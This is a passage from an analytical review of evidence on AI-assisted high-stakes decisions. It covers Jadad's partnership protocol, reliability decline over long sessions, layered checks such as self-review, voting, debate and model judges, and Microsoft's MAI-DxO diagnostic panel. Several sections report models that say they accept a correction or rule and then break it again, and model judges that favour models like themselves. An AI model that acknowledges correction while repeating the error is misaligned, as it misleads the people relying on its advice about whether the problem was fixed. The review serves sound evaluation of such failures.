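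This rule could lead to frequent restarts. Suppose each correction has an independent 50% chance of working. One relapse in eight would then persist after three corrections (0.5³), and a session with ten relapses would have only a 26% chance of reaching a decision (0.875¹⁰). Every restart repeats the full preparation. Some of the signs are hard to tell apart from good advice, since an honest adviser with little evidence about a launch should sound uncertain and may need to ask many questions.

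Before starting, the partners also agree to end the whole project if they find a clear inconsistency, if new evidence contradicts a key assumption, if their values visibly conflict, or if further analysis can't reduce the uncertainty. Taken literally, the last condition would rule out almost any launch, because nobody can be sure beforehand what customers and rivals will do. More practically, the firm could stop if, after a fixed amount of research, it still had no good evidence that the chance of success was above one third.

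Stopping can also be a mistake. On average, abandoning a launch with a 50% chance of success costs the firm twice as much as it saves by abandoning one with a 25% chance. A stop rule is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than two launches with a 25% chance for every one with a 50% chance.

### What Jadad did in 2025

Jadad developed the architecture between 29 August and 20 October 2025, in sessions lasting from under two hours to six hours. He was both the only investigator and the human partner. The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5, Llama and Grok 4. Newer models have since overtaken them.

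The work used three simulated ventures: a billion-dollar company with a single founder and AI agents, housing for older people on middle incomes, and an investment fund for businesses that try to relieve loneliness. For the single-founder company, Jadad set tight limits on money and time to see whether a model would recommend giving up when the evidence fell short.

Jadad started all seven models with that company. He picked the model that stayed in the partnership state longest, refined the prompts with it across the three ventures, and then tried the refined prompts on the other models. He judged qualitatively how readily each model entered the state, how long it stayed there, whether it detected its own relapses and whether it would recommend stopping.

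Jadad reports three discoveries:

- Models can reach a partnership state through an ordered sequence of prompts, but they need continued maintenance to stay in it. Five did so after the initial preparation, while ChatGPT-4o and Llama needed more and seemed less stable.
- Reliability declines over long sessions. Models resisted corrections more, wrote more fluently without better evidence and rushed to conclusions as they approached the limit on how much text they could process. Several short sessions worked better than one long session of the same total length.
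- A willingness to stop prevents people from spending heavily on fundamentally wrong ideas.

### Would the sessions have gone worse without it?

We can't tell whether the architecture helped, because Jadad did not compare it with an ordinary prompt or with a person working alone. He has studied bias for more than 30 years and might have drawn critical answers from these models just by asking good questions. He also wrote the prompts, used them and judged the results himself, with no independent rater blinded to which prompts had produced each transcript.

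The sessions continued until the person and model could stay in the partnership state until a final decision. Stopping only then made some success likely even if the method did very little. If each attempt had a 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Jadad doesn't report how many attempts failed.

The model used to refine the prompts was chosen because it lasted longest in the first trial. That result may have been partly luck, and the refined prompts may suit that model better than the others. The differences between models are therefore hard to interpret, as Jadad acknowledges.

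Some of the signs of relapse came from the models' own reports of a pull towards common patterns in their training and a reduced "cognitive load". Nobody can verify such reports from a conversation, and a model that had just read thousands of words about performance mode could easily produce them. Jadad agrees that outsiders can't verify the reports, but says he checked them against what the models did.

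The claim about stopping has the weakest support. The ventures were simulated, so nobody will find out whether the ideas the pair rejected would have failed.

Jadad anticipates much of this criticism. He describes the work as a source of hypotheses, not as proof that the method works, and says he judged the process because real outcomes are often unavailable before a decision. This is a fair defence of an exploratory study, but he goes well beyond hypotheses in the abstract, where he writes that the approach "demonstrates" that people and AI can form a partnership capable of preventing avoidable regret. He could also have run a first test on projects like the Kickstarter ones that Csaszar and colleagues used, whose results were known within weeks.

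The method may also work best for people who need it least. Jadad writes that models can safely admit ignorance or present unwelcome evidence only when the person tolerates uncertainty and welcomes challenge. A manager who is set on launching may do neither. Protection is also supposed to be mutual, but Jadad enforced the stop rules and had the final say, with no third person to catch his errors.

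Jadad also has a possible commercial interest. He declares in the paper that he is a consultant to Vivenxia, and his 2026 papers describe him as a principal and then the founder of Vivenxia Group. Much of the paper argues that the largest cloud computing companies could use the architecture to protect revenue, close deals faster and reassure regulators. It also warns that AI companies' multi-trillion-dollar valuations depend on proving their models useful in consequential decisions. This is another reason to want someone else to repeat his observations, though it doesn't make them wrong.

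### The decline over long sessions

Independent studies also find that models become less reliable over the course of a conversation. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions. Presenting the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once reduced accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions by up to 30% on average, and by up to 65% in some models. Models that had first declined to answer switched to wrong suggestions about as often as to right ones.

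Instructions can also lose their effect quickly. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and others in which models drifted significantly from their instructions in as few as eight rounds. Asking a model whether it remembers the rules is a poor check, because it may remember them and still break them. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), for example, models acknowledged a required format and then added an unrequested preface.

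Length alone may not be the cause. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work by Laban and others in which models received a task in pieces, answered too early and then anchored on those answers. If early answers cause much of the problem, a fresh session will help only if the person leaves out the old conclusions. Jadad's handover notes and records of earlier sessions could carry those conclusions into the new session.

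These studies back the advice to keep sessions short, but none of them tested the five layers.

### Corrections that did not last

Jadad's own follow-up, *AI Knows What's Wrong But Cannot Fix It* (2026), casts doubt on whether corrections work. Between December 2025 and February 2026, he tested seven systems on a child's skin complaint, a multi-million-dollar investment and interview questions about his own life. Each session began with a multi-layer protection architecture and warnings about known errors. All seven still made such errors. When Jadad corrected them, they described the error accurately, proposed a remedy and then repeated the error in a more sophisticated form. He calls this pattern "helicoid dynamics".

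In the investment case, the model designed an organisation and a marketing strategy before anyone had shown that customers would buy. Jadad told it to establish demand first. Its reply expressed agreement and listed sensible ways to do so, but then returned to strategy. A manager planning a launch could easily mistake such a reply for progress, since it contains an acknowledgement of the problem and a detailed plan.

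The 2025 paper listed immediate changes after short corrections as a benefit of partnership, but the later sessions suggest that such changes often don't last. However, the new study shares the old one's main weaknesses, a single investigator and no comparison group. Its findings also depend heavily on how that investigator classifies replies. For example, Jadad faulted one model for not asking about a patient's earlier treatment and another for asking how to proceed with the interview, which he counted as shifting the burden to the user.

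This was also not a full test of the architecture. Jadad did not completely standardise the opening text, and he let the skin-complaint session run for six rounds of correction and the interview session for ten. Under the 2025 rule, both should have ended after three. The user would then have had no answer, which is better than bad advice before a commitment of 10 million but doesn't give the firm a reliable adviser.

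In one partial exception, during a clinical session in March 2026, a model began asking about the patient's family and life history before suggesting causes, and continued for several turns. Jadad attributes the change to a demanding, realistic case that absorbed the model's capacity. A simpler explanation is that this was the model's second attempt at the case, and Jadad had just told it to start with the patient's history. The improvement had disappeared by the next session.

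Jadad concludes that organisations should route high-stakes decisions through protected partnership protocols, even though the models failed under such a protocol. He suggests that they might have failed more often without it, a hypothesis he leaves for others to test. He also reports that errors were worse and harder to correct when he stressed that a decision was urgent and irreversible. If others confirm this, emphasising the commitment point in a prompt could make the model's advice less reliable.

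### Tests that could settle the matter

The 2025 paper contains nine hypotheses, each with a proposed test and a result that would count against it. The most basic is that the protocol changes what people decide. Jadad proposes giving matched scenarios to people who use the full protocol, people who use the same model without it, and people who have no model. If the groups make similar errors, reverse their decisions equally often and take equally long, he accepts that the framework would serve little practical purpose.

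A change in behaviour could still be for the worse, so another hypothesis concerns results. Jadad suggests following matched decisions made with and without the protocol, using measures of success and loss chosen in advance. If the protocol cut the rate of disastrous decisions from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 434 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (by the same formula as for comparing two advisers), so many firms would have to pool their results.

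To test whether all five layers are necessary, Jadad would remove one at a time and see whether the errors that layer is meant to prevent become more common. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar trial for a three-layer system that supports group discussion. By its estimates, each arm of the trial needs 64 people to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and 100 to detect a difference of 0.4. Comparing the full architecture with five versions that each lack one layer would therefore take between 384 and 600 people.

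Jadad's priorities for replication are to test whether a shorter sequence would work, whether all the layers are necessary and whether the method works across different models. It would make more sense to test first whether the method improves decisions, because there is little point in shortening a procedure that has no effect.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or trial of the architecture. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) doesn't test it. It describes five ways of dividing decisions between people and AI, and Jadad acknowledges that perhaps none consistently performs better than the others.

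The closest controlled experiment tested a much simpler kind of partnership. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some learned to treat Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a "thought partner", and the rest had standard training in its features. On a writing task afterwards, the partnership group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.223). The test could have missed a real benefit, because 68% of the documents received full marks. In addition, 55% of the partnership group and 37% of the other group submitted nothing.

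In an earlier task on the same day, pairs in the partnership group had to discuss a plan aloud and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. They averaged 10.7 out of 22 and 73% produced a document, compared with 15.6 and 96% for pairs who worked however they liked. The two groups worked at different times of day, and the AI grader favoured longer documents, which accounted for about a third of the gap in scores. Farach and colleagues also found that many pairs could not carry out the procedure as intended, often because they failed to connect for the joint discussion. Jadad's protocol is far more elaborate, so anyone testing it should count abandoned sessions as well as completed decisions.

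## Do layers of checking improve judgements when tested?

Jadad's five layers remain untested, but researchers have separately tested similar checks, such as having models review their own answers, vote, argue or grade one another. A set of checks can help more when each check misses few errors, when they rarely all miss the same error, and when they reject few sound judgements.

### Three checks on one launch

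Suppose a firm puts every proposed launch through three checks, any of which can stop it, and each check misses 20% of errors. If the checks fail independently, an error gets past all three 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

Checks by similar models probably won't fail independently. If all three share a blind spot 30% of the time, so that they succeed or fail together, and are independent otherwise, then:

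errors that get through = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 6.56%

This is about eight times as many. A fourth check of the same kind would lower the figure only to 6.11%, and adding more could never bring it below 6%. If the checks shared a blind spot 10% of the time instead of 30%, three checks would let through 2.72%. A firm with several similar checks therefore gains more by making them less alike than by adding another.

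Checks also stop good launches. If each of the three checks wrongly rejects 10% of sound judgements, independently of the others, 27.1% of sound judgements fail at least one check (1 − 0.9³). The firm could instead stop a launch only when the judgement fails at least two checks.

The table compares these rules for 100 weak launches and 100 good ones. Each weak launch has a 25% chance of success and loses 2.5 million on average, while each good one has a 50% chance and gains 5 million on average. The cost is the losses on weak launches that are approved plus the gains missed on good ones that are rejected.

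| Rule | Weak launches let through | Good launches stopped | Expected cost (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 10% | 100 |
| Three independent checks, any can stop a launch | 0.8% | 27.1% | 137.5 |
| The same, with a blind spot shared 30% of the time | 6.56% | 27.1% | 151.9 |
| Three independent checks, two must object | 10.4% | 2.8% | 40 |

With no checks, the weak launches would cost 250 million. Three checks that can each stop a launch are better than no checks, but worse than a single check because they stop so many good launches.

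The order changes if a weak launch loses 60 million on average. One check then costs 1,250 million, the two-objection rule 638 million, and three independent checks, each with a veto, 184 million. Giving every check a veto therefore makes sense when a failure would be disastrous, but is too strict for ordinary commercial risks. False alarms cost less if a failed check leads to more research instead of a cancelled launch.

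### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Checking one model's answer with another company's model therefore does not guarantee an independent check.

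Those questions had known answers. The Kickstarter forecasts allow a rough estimate for uncertain outcomes. The rankings by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini had correlations of 0.74 and 0.71 with the money raised and, by the formula for averaging two forecasters, about 0.77 with each other. Some agreement is natural, since both models were partly right. Removing that part leaves the correlation between their errors:

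(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)) = (0.77 − 0.74 × 0.71) / √((1 − 0.74²)(1 − 0.71²)) ≈ 0.5

The same calculation for Gemini and the best investor gives about 0.4. Thirty projects are too few to reliably distinguish 0.4 from 0.5, so the investor's errors may have overlapped with Gemini's about as much as another model's did. The investor and the models had all read the same short summaries, so anything missing from a summary could have misled them all.

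### Self-review, voting and debate

Self-review means asking a model to look for faults in its own answer and revise it. When Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. A review adds no new information, and asking for faults may suggest to the model that there is one. At 95% accuracy, there are also 19 correct answers that a revision could make wrong for every incorrect answer it could fix.

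GPT-4 is now old, and current reasoning models recheck their own steps without being asked. They learned to do this largely on problems with checkable answers, so rechecking may help less with an estimate for a launch. Criticism also helps only if the model can act on it, but the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly responded to a reviewer by adding caveats.

Voting instead uses the extra computing to have the model answer the same question several times, and the most common answer wins. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an even older model, was right 76.7% of the time with one answer and 88.2% with a vote among nine. Debate, in which copies of the model read one another's answers and revised their own, was less accurate than voting, at 83.0% with the same total of nine answers.

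Taking a majority vote among a model's answers amplifies its tendency to be right or wrong. If each answer is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Adding votes can therefore make a wrong answer look more certain.

For probabilities, a firm would average the estimates instead of counting votes. The benefit is exact:

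average Brier score of the estimates − Brier score of their average = variance of the estimates

Estimates of 25%, 35% and 45% have a variance of 0.0067, so the squared error of their average is 0.0067 lower than the mean squared error of the individual estimates, whether or not the launch succeeds. For estimates of 43%, 45% and 47%, the gain is only 0.0003. Averaging is expected to do at least as well as picking one estimate at random, but it doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share. It can also do worse than the best forecaster, as the large FutureEval bot teams did.

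In another form of debate, two models defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Model judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one, while human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one.

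These are large gains, but the debaters could quote from a text that contained the answer. Two models arguing about a launch may have only the same market report to work from. Their debate could help a manager see which reading fits the report better, but it can't reveal a competitor that the report leaves out.

### One model playing five doctors

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, combines several of these checks. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors who discuss one patient. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the roles:

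- Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
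- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of tests are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After each discussion, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, the system starts with a two- or three-sentence summary. Another model, the gatekeeper, has the full file and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. Microsoft published its latest results in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The figures below come from two news accounts of the paper, Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026) and DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026).

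| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the panel | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| GPT-5 with the panel and a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| GPT-5 with the panel and a tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Physicians with reference material | 36.1% | $4,725 |

The panel beat the physicians by 47.1 percentage points, but GPT-5 alone beat them by 42.8. About nine tenths of the lead therefore came from the underlying model, and the panel added 4.3 points.

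On 304 cases, a gain of 4.3 points means 13 more correct diagnoses overall. How convincing this is depends on how many of GPT-5's wrong diagnoses the panel corrected and how many of its correct ones the panel made wrong. If those numbers were 20 and 7, luck would be an unlikely explanation (*p* ≈ 0.01), but if they were 40 and 27, the same net gain could easily be luck (*p* ≈ 0.11).

The 2025 version of the study found a similar effect with OpenAI's o3, whose accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9% with the panel. This gain of about ten cases was not statistically significant. Weaker models benefited more, and the average gain across all models was 11 points. Nori and colleagues suggest that the roles give weaker models a structure for reasoning, which stronger models need less.

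The panel's effect on cost is much larger. With the tighter budget, it was about as accurate as GPT-5 alone at less than a sixth of the cost. DoNews describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered several tests and missed the cause. The panel identified the patient's past stomach surgery and low fruit intake, and confirmed scurvy with a vitamin C test.

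The results don't show how much Dr. Challenger, rather than the other roles, contributed to such successes, because Nori and colleagues compared the whole panel with a short, plain prompt. When they read through cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed, they found that the panel often looked for contrary evidence while o3 seemed to stick with its initial judgement. But a plain prompt that asked the model to consider costs and alternatives might have achieved some of the same gain.

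The panel also used more computing than the model alone. Nori and colleagues didn't try to equalise the two, because running the model cost about $0.15 per case, which is negligible compared with thousands of dollars for medical tests. Ignoring the difference is reasonable for a hospital choosing a system, but it leaves open whether the discussion itself helped or whether the extra computing would have helped however it was used.

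The same problem affects the most accurate version, in which several panels worked separately and another panel chose the final diagnosis. It reached 85.5% accuracy, significantly better than o3 alone, but a vote among several ordinary runs of o3 would have been a fairer comparison. In real life, a patient would also have to undergo the tests ordered by every panel.

### What the diagnostic test leaves out

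Nori and colleagues could score the answers easily because every case had a known diagnosis. But every patient had a disease, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose one in a healthy person. In terms of the three checks above, the study shows how many errors get through but not how many sound judgements the system would reject.

The gatekeeper made diagnosis more straightforward than it is in ordinary medicine. When the system ordered a test that the original doctors had not done, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result. Because it had access to the final diagnosis, these results would tend to fit the right answer, whereas real tests sometimes mislead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found eight that might be problematic and none that gave away the diagnosis.

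The comparison with physicians is also limited because they were generalists who worked alone, whereas a hospital would often refer such patients to specialists or discuss them in a team. The system also outperformed the physicians on 325 more typical emergency cases, with 80.3% correct compared with their 46.8%, so its advantage isn't confined to rare diseases. But as Antipov notes, the researchers did not test treatment or patients' later health, and all 15 work for Microsoft and own its shares.

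Memory of the published cases is a less likely explanation for the results. In the 2025 study, the developers kept the 56 newest cases hidden until they had finished designing the system. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended, and the panel did about as well on the 56 as on the older cases.

A correct diagnosis is only part of a high-stakes decision, because the patient and doctor must still choose a treatment without knowing how the patient will respond.

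### A model as judge

One model can grade another's judgements, either to choose among several answers or to reject a bad one. In the 2025 diagnostic study, o3 graded each diagnosis on a five-point scale, and diagnoses that scored 4 or more counted as correct. Physicians checked 112 of the grades and disagreed with five. In four of those cases, they thought o3 had been too strict.

This is good agreement, especially since o3 was grading a panel that also ran on o3 and might have favoured its own reasoning. But the judge was given the correct diagnosis and only had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same illness, which is far easier than judging a diagnosis nobody has confirmed.

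Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on its own beliefs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If a judge and an adviser both believe that distinctive products usually win, the judge will probably approve a launch plan that the adviser bases on that belief. Judges can also reward the wrong qualities. In the Gap experiment, for example, the AI grader favoured longer documents.

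Before relying on a judge, a firm could test it on disguised plans for old product launches. The firm's own unpublished plans would be preferable, since the judge might recognise a famous product.

### Outside data

The other checks mostly rework information the model already has. A search, a database or an experiment can add new information, which may reveal an error that every copy of the model shares. In forecasting, Cassi's system became more accurate when it reviewed its estimates against market prices. Physicians diagnosing the hardest cases got 36.1% right with reference material and 22.3% without it. Some of that gain could come from physicians finding the answers online, since the original cases are published. The 2025 study had banned web searches for that reason.

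GPT-5 alone spent far more on tests than the panel did and was less accurate, so more data isn't always better. Dr. Test-Chooser's rule is to prefer tests whose results would differ depending on which diagnosis is right. A firm can apply the same rule to market research.

Take the launch with a 25% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose that 80% of successful products do well in a customer survey, but so do 70% of those that fail. A good survey multiplies the odds by 80/70, raising the chance only to 28%. If instead 60% of successes and 20% of failures attract enough advance orders, getting enough orders triples the odds and raises the chance to 50%, while getting too few lowers it to 14%. The firm needs a chance of at least one third to break even, so advance orders can change its decision but even a good survey can't.

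Outside data can help with major business decisions too. Qu, Kumar and Tong used machine learning to predict how share prices would react when companies announced acquisitions. According to Technology and Innovation Management's *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), such predictions improved the choice of deals and targets. The share-price reactions were uncertain in advance, but they don't show whether the acquisitions succeeded.

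A model can also misuse good evidence. Xiao and Yu's search agents often gave the wrong answer when the wrong document came first, even though the right one was on the same page. Outside data therefore works best as a check when the firm decides in advance what result would change its judgement.

### Human review

A human reviewer may have knowledge that the model lacks. But to improve on MAI-DxO's 83.2% accuracy, the reviewer would have to be about five times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one (83.2/16.8), even if they replaced every wrong diagnosis they rejected with the correct one.

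Physicians who solve 36% of these cases on their own could still meet that standard, because recognising a bad diagnosis may be easier than finding the right one. But the Microsoft study compared physicians with the system and did not test the two together. In the licensing-exam experiment by Cheng and colleagues, combinations of people and models remained less accurate than the models alone.

Review is more promising when the reviewer has information from a separate source. A doctor who examines the patient may notice something missing from the written file, and a sales manager may know that a large customer is about to leave. A reviewer who reads only the model's analysis is likely to miss the same things the model missed.

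Studies with real patients have begun, but the early ones will provide little evidence about rare errors. DoNews reports that 98 patients completed a feasibility study of AMIE, Google's medical AI, in which physicians supervised every conversation live. Even if a study of this size found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This study should show whether the system works with real patients, but it won't directly measure how well physicians catch its mistakes.

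### Decision analysis

Another approach gives the model a better procedure from the start. In decision analysis, the analyst lists the options, estimates the probability of each outcome, assigns it a value and chooses the option with the highest expected value. *LAMDA* (2026), short for "Large Language Model as Decision Analyst", gives this role to a language model.

The procedure can turn a vague disagreement into an estimate of how much resolving it is worth. Suppose the firm thinks it equally likely that the launch has a 25% or a 45% chance of success. At the average of 35%, the launch has an expected gain of 0.5 million (0.35 × 30 − 10). If the firm could first learn which figure was right, it would launch only at 45%, where the expected gain is 3.5 million. There is an even chance that 45% is right, so the expected gain before paying for the research would be 1.75 million. The firm should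 therefore pay up to the difference, 1.25 million, for research that would establish the right figure.

The calculation can be relied on only if its inputs are correct. If the true chance is 25% and the model uses only 40% and 45%, it will recommend launching immediately and assign no value to further research. A manager can at least see those two figures and question them, which is harder when a model returns only a recommendation.

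Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar procedure in *DeLLMa*, using decisions about which crops to plant and which shares to buy. The model listed the unknown factors, estimated their probabilities and compared possible results, and software then calculated the best choice. The method was up to 40% more accurate than the alternatives, though the average gain was smaller. The models tested are now old, but the researchers scored the choices against real harvests and prices.

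Telling a model to follow a formal method doesn't reliably improve its forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* and found that most made little difference. Mentioning base rates (how often similar events happen) helped slightly, but asking for Bayesian reasoning (the formal method for updating probabilities) made forecasts worse. Dr. Hypothesis, one of the roles in Microsoft's panel, has a similar instruction to update probabilities, which is another reason not to assume that every role helps.

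### Prompts based on how experts decide

In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) based their prompts on naturalistic decision-making, the study of how people decide in real situations with incomplete information. In their recognition-primed prompt, they told the model to compare a patient with familiar cases, imagine carrying out the usual decision and change it if it would not work. In their data-frame prompt, they told the model to form an interpretation, look for facts that contradicted it and consider alternatives.

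In one study, ten OpenAI models were given 45 real descriptions of symptoms and had to recommend emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment or self-care for each. Each combination of model, prompt and case was run ten times. Average accuracy rose from 63.3% with a plain prompt to 67.6% with the recognition-primed prompt and 66.7% with the data-frame prompt.

These averages are less impressive than they look, because 30 of the 45 patients needed an ordinary appointment and an adviser who always recommended one would also score 66.7%. But that adviser would miss both emergencies, which the models nearly always caught.

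The recognition-primed prompt helped most with self-care cases. The models correctly told patients to wait in 29.8% of answers, compared with 13.4% with the plain prompt, or about 213 more correct answers out of 1,300. But on the two emergency cases, errors rose from none to about four in 200 answers. The prompt therefore prevented roughly 53 unnecessary appointments for each emergency missed, and a missed emergency could easily do more harm than 53 unnecessary appointments. Two cases are far too few to estimate the real risk of missing emergencies.

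The gains also varied by model. The recognition-primed prompt raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 percentage points in the models that answer immediately but by only 2.7 in those that reason first. In Kopka and Feufel's statistical model, which uses odds instead of percentage points, the models that reason first gained more. The two versions of GPT-5.2, the newest model, showed no clear gain.

Part of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than from the expert decision-making method. The plain prompt asked only for an answer, while the other two asked for an analysis first. Testing another prompt that only told the models to think before answering would separate the two effects. The study also scored answers against the agreed opinions of two physicians, so it measured agreement with experts, not what happened to the patients.

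### Guided assistants and open chat

A firm can build such procedures into an assistant that guides a manager through a decision, or let the manager chat with a general model. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) built a system of several AI agents for strategy and tested it experimentally. They argue that a well-designed system can give a firm a competitive advantage that access to a generic model can't.

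The argument is plausible, because competitors can buy the same general model but may not have the same procedure or private data. However, a better procedure won't necessarily lead to better results, and the structured chatbot in Kanis and colleagues' experiment did not clearly improve people's choices.

Guidance may be most useful where models have a known weakness. Technology and Innovation Management summarises a study by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam in which models were better than people at finding possible analogies for a strategic problem, but not at judging which ones fitted. A guided assistant could ask the model for 20 earlier launches, then have the manager check whether each had similar customers, costs and competitors.

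### Which checks have faced uncertain outcomes?

Most of the evidence for layered checking comes from questions that already had answers. The table shows the kind of test behind each check.

| Check | Tests with known answers | Tests on uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | School mathematics, where it lowered accuracy | No comparable test |
| Voting or averaging | Mathematics and diagnosis, with clear gains | Forecasting tournaments, with mixed results for larger teams |
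| Debate | Mathematics and questions about stories | No comparable test |
| Model as judge | Diagnosis, with the answer supplied | No comparable test |
| Outside data | Diagnosis | Forecasts checked against market prices |
| Human review | Medical exam questions | Kickstarter rankings, where adding an investor's ranking did not help |
| Decision analysis | – | Past crop and share choices, with gains in older models |
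| Naturalistic prompts | Care-seeking advice, scored against physicians' opinions | No comparable test |

Averaging and outside data have the best support on uncertain outcomes, though mostly from short-range questions about public events.

Researchers could fill several of the gaps quickly by testing the checks on new ForecastBench questions. They could give one group of models extra compute for self-review, another for debate and a third for averaging, then compare the groups' Brier scores as the questions resolve. They would also need to record which errors the groups shared, since a check that does well on its own may add little to the others if it misses the same errors.

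## What makes a judgement defensible before its outcome is known?

A board has to approve or reject the 10 million launch before the product has sold anything, and even the eventual sales figures will partly reflect luck. The board can still judge how the firm reached its estimate: what evidence it used, what alternatives it considered and how hard anyone tried to prove the estimate wrong. Australian courts similarly assess company directors' conduct on the information reasonably available at the time, according to HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance*.

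A sound process does not guarantee a correct judgement, since a careful firm can still estimate a 25% chance at 45% while a careless one guesses correctly. The case for judging the process is that, over many decisions, careful firms should make fewer bad ones, but someone has to check this against results.

One large experiment suggests that ignoring outcomes once they are known is a mistake. In 2017, Welton Chang and others reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters who had to answer for their accuracy did better than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and both did better than those who answered for neither. Those who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. A firm that can't wait years to learn whether its launch succeeded can still score forecasts that resolve sooner, such as how many customers will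 place advance orders by February.

### Three methods designed for people

Several checks in layered AI systems resemble methods that psychologists developed for human teams. In Microsoft's diagnostic panel, a role called Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, which is similar to a premortem. In a premortem, as the psychologist Gary Klein described it in 2007, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each person writes down reasons for the failure before anyone speaks. This makes it easier to raise doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

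Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and others as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But the researchers studied only the explanations people gave, not whether they turned out to be correct. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people evaluated a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in it more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence helps a manager who estimates a 45% chance of success when the true chance is 25%, but it could also stop a launch that has a 50% chance of succeeding.

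A model can list reasons why almost any product might fail, so its list is mainly useful as a source of things to check. If one reason is that a rival might launch first, someone can find out whether the rival has started hiring.

Reference-class forecasting starts with the results of similar past cases and then considers what is special about the present one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg developed it for large construction projects. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and others found that rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planned. A planner who expects a new line to cost 100 million would therefore start from about 145 million. In forecasting tournaments, training in the use of comparison cases and other techniques improved people's accuracy by 6% to 11%. Mentioning base rates in a prompt helped models only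 slightly.

The firm has to choose the reference class, which may contain very few cases. If three of its last 12 launches succeeded, the success rate is 25%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%, which includes the break-even chance of one third. Adding other firms' launches would narrow the interval, but those products may have had different customers and costs.

In the mediating assessments protocol, which Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony published in 2019, a firm first lists the factors that matter to a decision, such as demand, competition and its ability to deliver. People then score each factor separately, preferably against comparable cases, and the firm discusses the overall decision only when all the scores are in. This is meant to stop a good impression of one factor from raising the scores of the others.

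The best evidence for the protocol comes from hiring. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and others estimated a correlation of 0.42 between structured interviews and later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews also use standard questions, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to separate scoring. The evidence may also apply less well to a firm entering new markets, which sees far fewer cases than a job interviewer. A firm that uses a model for the scoring should ask about each factor in a new conversation, because scores written in one reply can influence each other.

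Scoring each condition separately can also make a plan look better than it is. Suppose the launch needs strong demand, weak competition and reliable suppliers, each with an independent 70% chance. The chance of getting all three is only 0.7³, or about 34%, barely above the break-even point.

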